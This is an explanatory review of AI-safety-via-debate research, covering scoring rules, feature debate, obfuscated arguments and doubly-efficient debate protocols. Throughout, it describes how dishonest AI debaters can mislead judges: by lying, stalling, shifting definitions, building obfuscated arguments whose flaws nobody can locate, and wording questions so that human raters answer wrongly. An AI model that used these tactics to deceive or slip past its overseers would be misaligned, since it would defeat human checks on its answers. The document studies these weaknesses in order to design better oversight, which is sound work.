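4. After each turn, the debate ends with some probability.

The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose a debater has no honest replies left but can still think of a convincing dishonest one, which its opponent will refute if the debate continues. Let p be the probability that the debate ends before the refutation. If the penalty for being refuted were only 1 point, as in a zero-sum version, the dishonest reply would gain 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average, so the debater would always prefer lying to conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, the average gain is 1 − 2(1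 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative if p is below 1/2.

Kovařík had argued for zero-sum scoring in an earlier piece that the post quotes. He imagines a debater who spots a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if confusion means both debaters lose. More generally, he warns that debaters who can increase their combined reward may stop pointing out each other's mistakes.

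The post's scoring is open to this objection because every successful response lowers the two debaters' combined score by a point. Irving and colleagues had noted a related advantage of zero-sum rewards, which is that even debaters who remember past debates can't gain by treating a series of debates as anything other than separate games. Under the post's scoring, two debaters who met repeatedly could both benefit from a habit of not criticising each other.

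Rohin raised the more direct problem that a penalty meant to discourage lying can also discourage honest criticism. Suppose the first debater lies, and the second could refute the lie but expects the first to reply with a convincing lie. Refuting could gain the second debater 1 point or lose it 2, so it should stay silent if it thinks such a reply is more likely than not.

He also argued that unmodified zero-sum scoring can support honesty. His argument assumes that the true answer rests on a finite tree of claims, each of which the judge can verify if given the claims beneath it. An honest first debater states the answer and the claims that support it. If the opponent disputes one, the honest debater supports it in the same way, until the dispute reaches a claim the judge can check directly. In a debate of unlimited length, the honest debater always wins. If both debaters choose their answers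 simultaneously, honesty wins at least half the time. Half is also the value of any symmetric debate, so honesty is an equilibrium policy.

This argument depends on a rule that the opponent must challenge one of the honest debater's claims. The post's author gave the example of a debater who insists that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less than 6. When asked which of the other side's assumptions is wrong, the debater says it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows one of them must be. If the debate then follows the false argument, each claim can lead to another like it, and the debate may never reach the contradiction. Rohin replied that the rules could require the debaters to explore both arguments, which would take about twice as much work.

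The author saw a remaining weakness in the honest equilibrium under zero-sum scoring, because a debater facing a true answer may have nothing to lose by lying. If the opponent refutes the lie, the debater scores the same as if it had conceded, and if the opponent fails to, it scores higher. Hammond and colleagues discuss a stricter concept, trembling-hand perfection, which requires policies to remain optimal when players occasionally make mistakes. In games with two agents, it excludes any policy if another policy sometimes does better and never does worse. Conceding to a true answer would therefore be excluded if lying never lowered the debater's score.

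But the new scoring doesn't solve the problem either. If both honest and dishonest arguments always have convincing defeaters, nothing in the game distinguishes them. Rohin concluded that in that case no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium. If some honest arguments have no defeater, and debates last long enough to reach them, honest debaters can win under ordinary scoring.

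The author conceded the point in the comments, writing that the claimed benefit needed "some pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall." In an edit to the post, the author admitted having given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. The author still thought honest refutations might be easier to find than dishonest ones, which would be a reason to expect debaters to learn honesty in training even if a sufficiently capable debater could answer any argument. But the author acknowledged that it would be hard to gain confidence in the assumptions this requires.

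## When honest answers win in a simple model of evidence

It is hard to prove that an honest argument in ordinary language can survive every reply. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey avoid this problem by studying debates in which every argument must be a true statement of a single fact. They define a general debate game, which gives "favours the truth" an exact meaning, and then prove results for the restricted version, which they call feature debate.

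### The debate game

The general game starts with a set of possible worlds and a prior probability for each. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Nature draws a world w from the prior, and both debaters see w and the question.
2. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously.
3. They take turns making arguments until the rules end the debate.
4. The judge performs one experiment, a check that reveals something about w.
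5. Each debater receives a utility between −1 and 1, and the two utilities sum to zero.
6. The answer of the debater with the higher utility becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random.

The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the truth. For a question with a single right answer, it might be 0 for that answer and 1 for any other. If the question is where to eat, it might measure how dissatisfied the diner would be.

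A debate is truth-promoting within ε if no Nash equilibrium can lead to an error above ε in any world that the prior allows. One bad equilibrium or one unlucky outcome is enough to fail this standard. Kovařík and Carey also define a weaker version that averages the error over worlds and outcomes but still has to hold in every equilibrium.

Both debaters see the world and hear every argument, so an analyst can first compute the value of the arguing stage for each pair of answers, then use those values to solve for which answers the debaters choose, as in the two-stage example with rebuttals.

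### Revealing one feature at a time

A feature debate represents a world as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. The question is what value some function f of those features takes, also between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.7 might represent a probability or a degree. The model generalises the game in which Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit.

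The debate lasts N rounds. In each round, both debaters reveal one feature that nobody has revealed yet, and a random draw decides who starts. The judge then forms a final belief b, the expected value of f given the prior and the 2N revealed features. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, debater 1's utility is

u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and debater 2's is the negative of this. Each debater wants its own answer to be close to b and its opponent's to be far away.

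This judge knows the correct prior and exactly how every feature bears on the question, and calculates expectations without error. But they can take in only 2N facts, and they update on each fact as if nobody had selected it.

This game could be drawn as a causal graph, though Kovařík and Carey don't do so. The features would have arrows into the judgment J, and the debaters' statements would determine which features the judge sees. The truth can affect the verdict because debaters can only reveal the features' true values.

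### The range of optimal answers

When the answers differ, the debater with the higher answer wants to push b up, and the other wants to push it down. Where b ends may depend on who speaks last. Call it B↓ if the debater pushing down speaks last and B↑ if the debater pushing up does. With one round,

B↓ = max over i of min over j of b(i, j)

B↑ = min over i of max over j of b(i, j)

where the first speaker reveals feature i and the second reveals feature j. With N rounds, the maximum and minimum alternate N times. B↓ is never greater than B↑, because speaking second can't hurt. The second speaker can always follow the plan it would have used as first speaker, by ignoring its opponent's latest argument.

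Each order is equally likely, so the average distance between an answer a and the judge's final belief is

D(a) = ½|a − B↓| + ½|a − B↑|

Debater 1's expected utility is D(a₂) − D(a₁), so it should choose the answer with the smallest D, whatever its opponent does. Suppose B↓ is 0.3 and B↑ is 0.7. An answer of 0.5 is always 0.2 away from the final belief. An answer of 0.3 matches the final belief half the time and is 0.4 away the other half, so it is also 0.2 away on average. An answer of 0.8 is 0.3 away on average. Every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally good, and any answer outside that range is worse.

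So the optimal answers are exactly those between B↓ and B↑, and the largest possible error is the distance from the true answer, f(w), to the farther end of this interval. Kovařík and Carey prove this as a lemma. One formula in their appendix is wrong for answers outside the interval, but the lemma still holds by the calculation above.

The random order matters. If the same debater always spoke second, it would answer 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and its opponent would choose answers within the interval that average 0.5.

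### How many rounds a question needs

If f depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds is truth-promoting. Each debater has N arguments, enough to reveal every relevant feature alone. The debater pushing up can stop b from ending below f(w), and the one pushing down can stop it from ending above. Both ends of the interval therefore equal f(w), so the only optimal answer is the true one. The result doesn't really depend on the judge's prior, because the judge has nothing left to estimate once the relevant features are known.

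With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee can fail badly. For example, a debate might have two rounds and three relevant features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is the exclusive-or of the features, which is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1 and 0 otherwise. In this case all three equal 1, so the correct answer is 1.

Alice answers 1 and reveals that the first two features equal 1. Bob answers 0 and uses his two turns to reveal irrelevant features. The third feature is still hidden and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the judge's belief is ½, as it was before the debate. Either debater can keep the judge's belief at ½ this way, so B↓ and B↑ are both ½, and the only optimal answer is ½. A debater who gives that answer against an opponent who gives the correct one gets a utility of ½. The error is ½ in every world, although the debaters had four arguments between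 them and three would have settled the question.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. The judge starts and ends at ½, so the debate is useless but doesn't mislead anybody.

The result also depends on the judge inferring nothing from what the debaters leave out. Suppose the rules allow only 0 and 1 as answers, and the judge decides by the features if all three are known and otherwise sides with whoever revealed more of them. Say Alice has the correct answer. If Bob reveals none of the features, Alice reveals two and wins. If he reveals any, she can reveal the rest, which proves her right. Under this rule the debater with the correct answer always wins, whoever speaks first. Kovařík and Carey don't consider such a judge, but Glazer and Rubinstein's work on persuasion similarly shows how a judge following a rule can reach the right conclusion from what a debater leaves out.

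The error reaches its maximum of 1 on a different question, which asks whether N + 1 features all equal 1. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side must reveal every relevant feature and the other only has to avoid helping. In their proof, each feature is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so a hidden feature has probability 0 of being exactly 1. If all N + 1 features do equal 1, Alice can reveal N of them, but the judge still believes the answer is 0. Both debaters therefore answer 0, even though the correct answer is 1.

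This proof wouldn't work if the features were fair coin flips, as they are in the paper's informal explanation. With one such feature hidden, the judge's belief and the error would both be ½. A larger error requires more hidden features. With three hidden, the judge's belief would be 1/8 and the error would be 7/8.

The world that produces an error of 1 also has zero probability under the proof's prior. The expected error on that question is zero, because the answer is almost always 0 and the debaters say so. The exclusive-or question has an expected error of ½. Questions like exclusive-or are therefore a bigger concern for designers who care about typical performance than for those who fear rare disasters, for whom unfair questions matter more.

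### Surprises, stalling and the last word

Exclusive-or questions can also make the judge very confident and easy to sway. Suppose there are two relevant features, each with only a 1% chance of being 1, and the debate has one round. Both features turn out to be 1, so the correct answer is 0. The judge initially gives the answer 1 a probability of about 2%.

If the debater pushing the judge's estimate up speaks last, the judge ends at 99%. This debater reveals one of the two 1s if its opponent has revealed something irrelevant, and something irrelevant if its opponent has revealed a 1. If the debater pushing the estimate down speaks last, the judge ends at about 2%. Every answer from 2% to 99% is therefore optimal. In longer debates of this kind, each argument can swing the judge from near-certainty in one direction to near-certainty in the other.

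A judge with the correct prior would meet this world only once in 10,000 debates. But Kovařík and Carey note that such behaviour might become normal with a biased judge, for instance one who thinks common features are rare.

The example suggests that designers can test a debate without knowing the true answer, by reversing the order of speakers. When both debaters answer optimally, the second speaker's expected utility equals the difference between the answers, which can be as large as B↑ − B↓. The true answer must be at least half that gap away from at least one of B↑ and B↓, so the worst-case error is at least half the gap. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

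But a small difference between orders is no reason to trust the debate. In the three-feature exclusive-or question and the unfair question, the order makes no difference (B↓ equals B↑), and the answers are still wrong. A difference between orders also has more than one possible cause, because real judges may favour whoever speaks first through anchoring or framing.

A debater can also win by using up the judge's patience. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, the question depends on some ordinary features, one feature that may reveal a problem, and another that may reveal its solution. Both the problem and the solution exist in the actual world, but the judge initially ignores them because they are so unlikely. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the correct answer drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution.

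One wasted turn may not matter much, but a question can contain many such problems, and a solution can take several facts to explain. If Alice needs three turns to establish her answer and two more to deal with a distraction that Bob can raise in one, four rounds aren't enough.

Stalling doesn't contradict the theorem about N rounds, because the problem and its solution are both features on which the answer depends. But it makes the theorem less useful, because a designer choosing a safe length for the debate has to count every fact that could raise or answer an objection, including objections that nobody would think of in advance. One proposed way to detect stalling is to test whether a debate has made the judge better able to pass an exam on the subject.

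### Independent evidence

Debates work better when arguments are like independent pros and cons. Kovařík and Carey consider a hidden yes-or-no fact X and assume that the features are independent of one another given X. The strengths of the arguments then add on a logarithmic scale, as they did for the judge with a wrong starting belief. The debaters are asked how probable X is given all the features, so the "true answer" is the belief of a judge who has seen every feature.

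Suppose the judge starts with even odds on X. Two arguments support X, with strengths 3 and 1, and two oppose it, each with strength 2. With base-2 logarithms, a strength of 3 multiplies the odds by 8. Each debater uses its strongest argument first.

| Length | Supporting arguments | Opposing arguments | Final log-odds | Judge's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Two rounds | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 50% |

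The correct answer is 50%, because the evidence on the two sides balances. With only one round, the supporter's best argument outweighs the opponent's, and both debaters should answer 67%. The order of speakers doesn't matter, because each debater uses its own best arguments either way. This kind of debate always has exactly one optimal answer, but that answer may be wrong if the debate is too short.

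Short debates favour the side with a few strong arguments over the side with many weak ones. If X has one supporting argument of strength 3 and twenty opposing arguments of strength ½, the supporter is ahead for the first five rounds, and the two sides are tied after the sixth. A judge who heard all the arguments would put the log-odds of X at −7.

If debaters present their strongest arguments first, though, the judge can work out the most that the unheard arguments could add. Suppose a debater's latest argument had strength ½ and four rounds remain. Its remaining arguments can add at most 2 in total, so the judge can stop the debate early if the debater needs more than that to overtake its opponent.

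The same reasoning limits the judge's error at the end of the debate. Suppose a question depends on at most ten features, the debaters have revealed six, and neither debater's last argument had a strength above ½. The other four features can shift the log-odds by at most 4 × ½ = 2, so the odds are wrong by at most a factor of 4. These limits rely on debaters choosing their evidence strategically, which the judge in the model otherwise ignores. They fail if a debater holds back a strong argument.

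### When later details matter less

Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that reveal only part of a feature. Each argument gives the next binary digit of one feature, which halves the range of its possible values. A judge might learn first that a number is above 0.5 and then that it is above 0.75, much as one might learn a person's city before their street.

The model assumes that each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Formally, for any two worlds w and w′,

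|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L × (½|w₁ − w₁′| + ¼|w₂ − w₂′| + ⅛|w₃ − w₃′| + …)

where L is a constant that limits how much the answer can vary. Either debater can then narrow down the possible answers by itself. It reveals a digit of feature 1, then one digit each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n such passes, which take 1 + 2 + … + n rounds, the error is at most

L × (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

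This is L/2 after three rounds, about 0.31L after six, and about 0.19L after ten. The opponent can't prevent it, because revealing any digit only narrows the range further.

The published theorem states a simpler bound for N rounds, L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down, but the last step of Kovařík and Carey's proof doesn't establish it. For ten rounds it would give 0.125L, a tighter bound than the 0.19L that the proof supports. The general conclusion still holds because the error shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer. Debate can give approximately correct answers without revealing everything if designers know in advance which details matter most. That is plausible for a survey, where each extra response changes the average less, but much less plausible for a question whose answer could be reversed by one overlooked fact.

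### Lies about features

All these results assume that debaters never lie about features. Kovařík and Carey defend this assumption by arguing that lying won't benefit a debater if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. Their judge can check one feature per debate, which may be enough if the penalty for a single proven lie exceeds what the debater could gain from all its lies.

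The defence works only if the opponent recognises the lie and has a chance to object to it, which requires an extra turn if the lie comes in the last argument. The judge must also check the right feature, and the check must work. False accusations need a penalty too, or a dishonest debater could make one to waste the judge's only check.

An invented example shows how reliable detection has to be. Suppose an honest argument has a utility of 0, an undetected lie has a utility of g, and a detected lie has a utility of −1, the lowest the game allows. If the chance of detection is c, lying has an expected utility of (1 − c)g − c, so honesty is better when c is above g/(1 + g). If g is ½, this threshold is one third. If detection takes four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, c is about 41%, and lying is still better than honesty when g is above about 0.69.

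Without any checks, the guarantee no longer holds. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models debaters who defend assigned answers with messages that nobody verifies and that don't directly affect the debaters' payoffs. A debater can therefore say the same things whether its answer is right or wrong. There is always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the correct answer, so in the worst case even an ideal judge does no better than without the debate.

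Chen and colleagues point out that this is compatible with experiments in which debate helped, because other equilibria can be informative. In feature debate, the uninformative equilibrium doesn't have to exist, because the true features limit what each debater can say.

Chen and colleagues also claim that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive debate, but their definitions compare the best collaborative equilibrium with the worst competitive one. Their collaborative debaters also earn utility for how informative their messages are about the correct answer. A trainer who doesn't know that answer can't calculate this reward, and can only encourage informative messages in other ways.

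Human judges may benefit from the kind of evidence that feature debate assumes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence ruled correctly more often than others. The paper cautions that this association doesn't show that directing judges towards such evidence would make them more accurate.

### Claims larger than a single fact

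Excluding lies about features also excludes false claims about anything larger than a feature, which may be a more serious limitation. People arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat don't list pixels. In Kovařík and Carey's example, one debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They then make smaller and smaller claims until one debater contradicts itself or says something the judge can check, such as the colour of a pixel. Kovařík and Carey regard high-level claims, like the ones about the ear and the collar, as critical to the success of debate, but their theorems don't cover them.

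With these claims, the judge could settle the three-feature exclusive-or question by checking a single feature, much as subtotals settled the sum of eight numbers. Alice says that the first two features contain an even number of 1s and that the third feature is a 1. To dispute her answer, Bob must dispute one of these claims. If he disputes the claim about the third feature, the judge checks that feature. If he disputes the claim about the first two, Alice says that each of them is a 1, Bob picks one to deny, and the judge checks that one. With 1,000 features, Alice could keep splitting the disputed group in half and reach a single feature in about ten steps, whereas an N-round feature debate would need 1,000 rounds. The same method works for the unfair question and for stalling.

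As with the subtotals, the judge has to accept undisputed claims, and a debater has to say which claim it rejects. Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling high-level claims with a Bayesian network and having debaters argue about the values of its nodes. But unless debaters can also challenge each other's claims, the network would only give them more kinds of evidence to present.

Challenges don't fully remove the difficulty, because some questions may not divide into parts that a judge can check separately, and a debater may not know which part of a false argument is wrong. The second problem doesn't arise in feature debate, where both debaters are assumed to see the entire world and to be able to work out the consequences of every fact.

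## Debaters with limited computing power

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, can model debaters that can't work out every consequence of what they see.

It deals with yes-or-no questions and groups them into classes according to how the work grows with the length n of the question:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³.
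- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a timetable without clashes may be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

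P lies inside NP, which lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

### What perfect debaters could establish

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which questions a debate could then settle. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The range of questions the debate can settle depends on how many statements they make.

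| Statements | Alice wins under optimal play if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge accepts the claim unaided | P |
| One | some statement by Alice makes the judge accept | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that makes the judge accept whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P, a class that contains NP |
| A number polynomial in n | Alice has a winning reply at every turn | PSPACE |

"AI safety via debate" proves that, for every problem in PSPACE, optimal debate gives the right answer with some polynomial-time judge and some polynomial number of statements.

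For example, let x, y and z each be true or false, and consider the claim that there is an x such that, for every y, there is a z for which "x or y" is true and y differs from z. Alice chooses x and z, because the claim requires only that suitable values of them exist. Bob chooses y, because the claim must hold for every value of y.

1. Alice sets x to true.
2. Bob sets y to true.
3. Alice sets z to false.
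4. The judge substitutes the three values, finds that both conditions hold, and rules for Alice.

If Bob had set y to false, Alice would have set z to true and still won. If she had opened by setting x to false, Bob could have beaten her by setting y to false. If Alice instead had to choose z before Bob chose y, the claim would be false, and Bob would win by setting y to the value she chose for z.

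With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but the debate takes 100 moves and the judge checks only one combination. The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of the transcript a judge has to inspect. For a question that a circuit with a million logic gates could answer, the bound is about 23 bits.

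To choose well at the first move, Alice may have to consider an astronomical number of continuations. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the counts, and the debaters keep halving the disputed range, as with the subtotals for eight numbers, until the judge tests a single number. For n = 200, that takes about 200 rounds. But Alice has to know the true counts, and the fastest method that they cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 200. Their theorem still applies because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

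### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. Judges without the debaters' expertise were supposed to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

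Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous terms. In the iceberg debates, a debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending one step and the ice plus the trapped air when defending the next. The team then added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate, so an opponent that changes definitions risks contradicting itself.

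Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that, even after these changes, a dishonest debater can often build a long argument in which neither side can find the mistake, though both know the conclusion is false. They call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. Bob picks an unrelated claim A that both debaters think is as likely true as not, and asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which requires finding out whether A is true. If Alice asks him to defend "A", he picks another uncertain claim B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". He can split "A implies F" in the same way, which makes four claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After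 k rounds of splitting, there are 2ᵏ claims and still only one is false.

Suppose the judge can check 20 of the final claims, and Alice has no idea where the error is.

| Rounds of splitting | Final claims | Chance that 20 checks find the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% |

Alice can usually pick the faulty half of an argument and still lose most debates, because she has to pick correctly at every split. If the debate follows a single path through ten splits and she is right 90% of the time at each, she reaches the error in 35% of debates. She would need to be right about 93% of the time at each split to win half of them.

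In the two-stage game with rebuttals, both debaters chose the wrong answer once r, the chance that a rebuttal beats a misleading argument, fell below one half. Here, with ten rounds of splitting, r is about 0.02.

The judge can't fix this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. If Alice gives a correct argument with 1,024 steps, Bob can claim that it has an error somewhere but that he doesn't know where. A correct argument always passes 20 random checks, and Bob's obfuscated one passes 98% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that an argument is correct. The judge will nearly always accept Bob's false argument if they accept whatever passes the checks, but they will reject Alice's correct one if they reject whatever they can't check in full.

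Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that a standard test can show to be composite without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be wrong, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is wrong could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would cause problems in a real debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard and the test is easy, and would therefore expect any error in the test's proof to be found. They found it much harder to tell honest physics arguments from dishonest ones. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

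This evidence comes from a small group of people debating a few problems. According to a reply in the comments on the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A reader suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may rest on intuition built up over many problems, which the expert can't justify to a layperson step by step.

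If the problem is general, debate loses most of the power that the PSPACE theorem seemed to give it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use randomness. Roughly, the debater must be able to write out the whole argument, and a checker with comparable resources must be able to verify it.

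### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study how much human effort debate can save when the debaters have limited computing power. They model the human as a human-judgment oracle, a black box that answers a simple yes-or-no question in a single step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also use this oracle.

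The task is to carry out a set of instructions that sometimes call for human judgment. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The oracle decides whether a study has a clear flaw. If the whole job takes T steps, a person who checked it directly might have to answer nearly T questions.

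The debaters are called provers, and a simple program called the verifier applies the rules. When a human gives the same answer every time to the same question, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the work, including her prediction of what a human would say to each question.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step alone, asking a human at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins. If it is wrong, Bob wins.

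If Alice's conclusion is correct, she can write an accurate transcript, and nothing Bob points to will fail the check. If it is incorrect, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself and looking for the first difference from Alice's transcript. Either way, the honest debater does only slightly more work than the task requires, on the order of T log T. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it keeps computation low for both the honest debater and the judge.

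Bob can always find the error here because the transcript is short enough for him to reproduce in full and he can predict the human's answer to every question in it. Neither condition holds for an obfuscated argument. In the model, both provers can consult the oracle freely, but only the verifier's questions go to real people. The provers' free access represents what a trained system has learned about human judgment.

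#### When human answers vary

People disagree with one another and with themselves, so the paper also treats the oracle as random, answering "yes" to each question with some probability. At every step, Alice states that probability, and the provers use it to draw an answer together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. As long as one of them picks uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random, so neither can rig the draw. The answer is "yes" if the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability and "no" otherwise, and the work continues from that answer.

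Bob can stop the process at any step and dispute the probability. Suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in some study. If Bob disputes this, the verifier asks many human raters whether they find a clear flaw in the study. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins otherwise.

Small errors could add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If the probability of each "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. A plan that requires 100 separate "yes" answers can be very sensitive. If each has a 99.9% probability, all 100 are "yes" about 90% of the time, but at 98.9% each, that falls to about 33%.

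The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K² but does not otherwise depend on T, so the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T. Even when K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers. Its constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't establish how many.

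#### Which questions it covers

The protocol covers any question that a person could in principle settle by following a polynomial number of steps and judging each one. It also covers questions where a debater first proposes a solution, such as a research plan or a draft contract, and the steps check whether it is good. In that case the efficiency guarantee doesn't count the honest debater's work to find the solution.

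*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an extension of debate to cover reasoning that is short for an AI system but far too long when written for people. Suppose a system solves a problem in 10,000 steps, and each takes another 10,000 steps to explain to a human. The full explanation would have 100 million steps. Instead, Alice could write out her own 10,000 steps, let Bob dispute one, and explain only that one to the human, for a total of 20,000 steps.

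But a step may now be a claim that neither debater can check. Alice could assert, for each of 10,000 ranges, that a large number has no factor in that range, when one or two of these assertions are false and nobody knows which. This makes obfuscated arguments possible again. Prover-estimator debate and later protocols are meant to handle them in other ways.

#### Why there are two provers

A theorem of complexity theory shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true PSPACE claim, but has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. The proof requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem fails for computations that consult a black box. Using two competing provers avoids this limitation.

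*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover methods for two special cases. In one, the computation is robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle wouldn't change its output. In the other, the oracle has a particular algebraic form. The paper objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. The objection about equal ability is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, whose guarantee holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power but still requires one debater to play the honest strategy.

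### The guarantee as a statement about payoffs

An appendix to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper restates the result as a zero-sum game. Alice's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts her claim, and Bob's is the probability that it doesn't. Let h₁ and h₂ be their honest policies. With c and s as the protocol's guaranteed bounds,

if the correct answer is yes, u₁(h₁, π₂) ≥ c for every π₂

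if the correct answer is no, u₂(π₁, h₂) ≥ 1 − s for every π₁

When human answers are fixed, c is 1 and s is 0, so the debater defending the correct answer can always win. When the answers are random, c is 3/5 and s is 2/5, so that debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that debater's chance of winning.

So in every Nash equilibrium, the debater on the correct side wins at least that often, since otherwise it could gain by switching to the honest policy. When the human's answers are fixed, honesty is also a dominant strategy for that debater, because it guarantees a win.

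The guarantee gives the debater on the wrong side no incentive to be honest. As in other zero-sum debates, that debater may have nothing to lose by lying. The theorem shows that an honest policy exists within the debater's computing limits, but not that training will find it.

Unlike Irving and colleagues, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the debate running after training, with no human involved. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

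### The oracle in a causal graph

None of these papers draws its model as a causal graph, and the following translation of the three-step protocol is new. It adds two nodes to the published diagram of debate: X, the question that the verifier sends to a human, and H, the human's answer.

| Arrows | What they represent |
|---|---|
| Q → A¹, Q → A², A¹ → A² | Both debaters know the task, and Bob reads Alice's transcript before he names a step. |
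| A¹ → X, A² → X | Bob's choice selects a step, and Alice's transcript supplies its content. |
| X → H | The human sees this question and nothing else. |
| Q → J, A¹ → J, A² → J, H → J | A fixed rule checks the selected step, using the human's answer if the step calls for one. |
| J → R¹, J → R² | The verdict sets both rewards. |

In the published diagram, J is the human's judgment of the whole debate, so any sentence could sway it. Here, the protocol determines most of the verdict, and the human answers one narrow question. If Bob disputes step 4,000, a compliment to the judge in step 12 has no path to J. This leaves fewer paths from a debater's words to the verdict, and a designer can trace which words reach a person.

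Modelling an obfuscated argument requires one more node, L, for the location of the flaw. In the three-step protocol, Bob can work out L from the transcript, as if there were an information link from L to A². He can't do this in an obfuscated argument, so the modeller should leave that link out.

One path through the human remains, A¹ → X → H → J → R¹, with a matching one for Bob. By the graphical test for instrumental control incentives, the graph still admits an incentive to influence the human's answer, for example by wording a step so that the question misleads. The oracle model assumes this is harmless, because it defines the correct answer to the whole task as the one the instructions produce when the oracle answers every question. The oracle therefore can't be wrong about X, and if clever wording would lead a person to say "yes", then "yes" is correct. This definition removes manipulation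 of the human from the model but doesn't show that the protocol prevents it.

Adding a separate node W for the true answer to the graph shows what this leaves out. Suppose a transcript contains 10,000 questions, and people would answer 100 of them wrong. Bob chooses which question to check, so if Alice records the true answers, he can pick one of those 100 and win every time, whereas a random check would hit one only 1% of the time. Alice does better to record the answers people would give, including the mistaken ones. She then survives any challenge, but her transcript contains 100 errors and its conclusion may be false.

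Making the oracle random lets the protocol handle disagreement among people, but not a mistake that most of them share. If 80% of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the protocol treats 80% as the right probability, and a debater who states a lower one loses the dispute.

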